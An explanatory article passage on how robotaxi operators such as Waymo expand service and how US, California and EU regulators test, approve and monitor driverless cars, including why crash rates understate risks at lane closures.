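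In a staged entry, an operator adds cities, road types and conditions one at a time. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas but offered freeway service in only some of them. Approval requirements can add stages. CBS News reported that Waymo had the DMV's permission to expand into San Diego but still needed approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

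A cautious start limits the number of cars exposed to an unknown defect, but it reveals the defect only if the cars encounter a situation that triggers it. For example, three dry months in a new city don't test how the cars handle its floods. Before each expansion, an operator could require its cars to have encountered a minimum number of specific situations, such as coned-off lanes, instead of counting only weeks or miles.

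### What regulators ask for before and after release

No US federal agency approves a driving system before release. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA steps in when a defect appears. A recall filing has to describe the defect, the events that led to the decision to recall, and the remedy. Waymo's freeway and flood filings contain no test results, so an outsider can't judge from them how thoroughly the company checked its fixes. A recall query, like the one on school buses, lets NHTSA examine this afterwards.

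Federal incident reporting focuses on crashes, so a car that drives the length of a closed lane without hitting anything may not appear in the crash data. In NHTSA's *Investigation* PE24016, from 2024, Waymo had reported its collisions under a standing federal order, but the agency used publicly available reports to identify cars that had entered construction zones.

California requires more before release. Under rules the DMV approved on April 28, 2026, a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) gives the minimum for ordinary cars as 50,000 miles in each phase. If a type of failure never occurred in 50,000 miles, its true rate could still be as high as one in about 17,000 miles, by the same arithmetic as for flawless test runs.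 Testing for 50,000 miles can expose frequent faults but is far too short to expose rare ones.

The same rules require companies to report more after release, including system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, according to Sierra Daily News. Companies must also give the DMV incident details within 72 hours, or 24 in serious cases, and answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Some provisions took effect immediately and others follow in stages, according to TTNews' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

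The DMV can now restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or weather conditions without withdrawing its permit. Cruise, another robotaxi company, had earlier lost its DMV permits both to deploy and to test without a driver. WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must provide sufficient evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before they can return to the state's freeways. The published conditions don't specify a test, number of runs or pass rate.

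Under the European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, number 2022/1426, authorities must examine the manufacturer's safety management and test the vehicle before they approve the type, and the manufacturer must report safety problems in service. ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, offers a method for choosing test scenarios. It groups dangerous situations by whether the disturbance affects perception, the surrounding traffic or control of the vehicle. The Bay Area events suggest that testers should combine these groups, because a closure that is hard to recognise and a hazard in the next lane belong to different ones.

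### What crash rates leave out

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than its recalls might suggest. Rivers notes that the company's own figures show 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. An analysis of federal data in L.A. Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also supports this, showing that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but Waymo had also put more cars on the road.

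According to a California State Assembly paper, Waymo has driven 61.5 million miles since 2023. That is enough to draw firm conclusions about common types of collision, but not about fatal crashes.

A crash rate is a good measure of whether people are safer overall with these cars on the road, but it barely reflects the danger at closures. The 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused no collisions, so they did not add to the crash rate. Suppose human drivers would have 20 serious crashes over some distance and a robotaxi fleet has one, which is 95% fewer. If the fleet also entered 11 closures, each with a 5% chance of a serious crash, its expected total would rise to 1.55, still 92% fewer than human drivers. More than a third of the fleet's remaining risk would then come from closures, and much of the risk at closures would fall on road workers.

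The comparison also depends on where and in what conditions the cars drive. When an operator removes freeways or storms from its service, its cars avoid dangers that human drivers still face. A fair benchmark has to use human crashes on the same kinds of road and in the same conditions, and it has to change whenever the operator's restrictions change.

The recall documents list 11 entries into closures but not how many closures the cars encountered. An operator would need both counts to measure reliability at closures, because 11 entries would be a failure rate of 1% in 1,100 encounters but 0.01% in 110,000.
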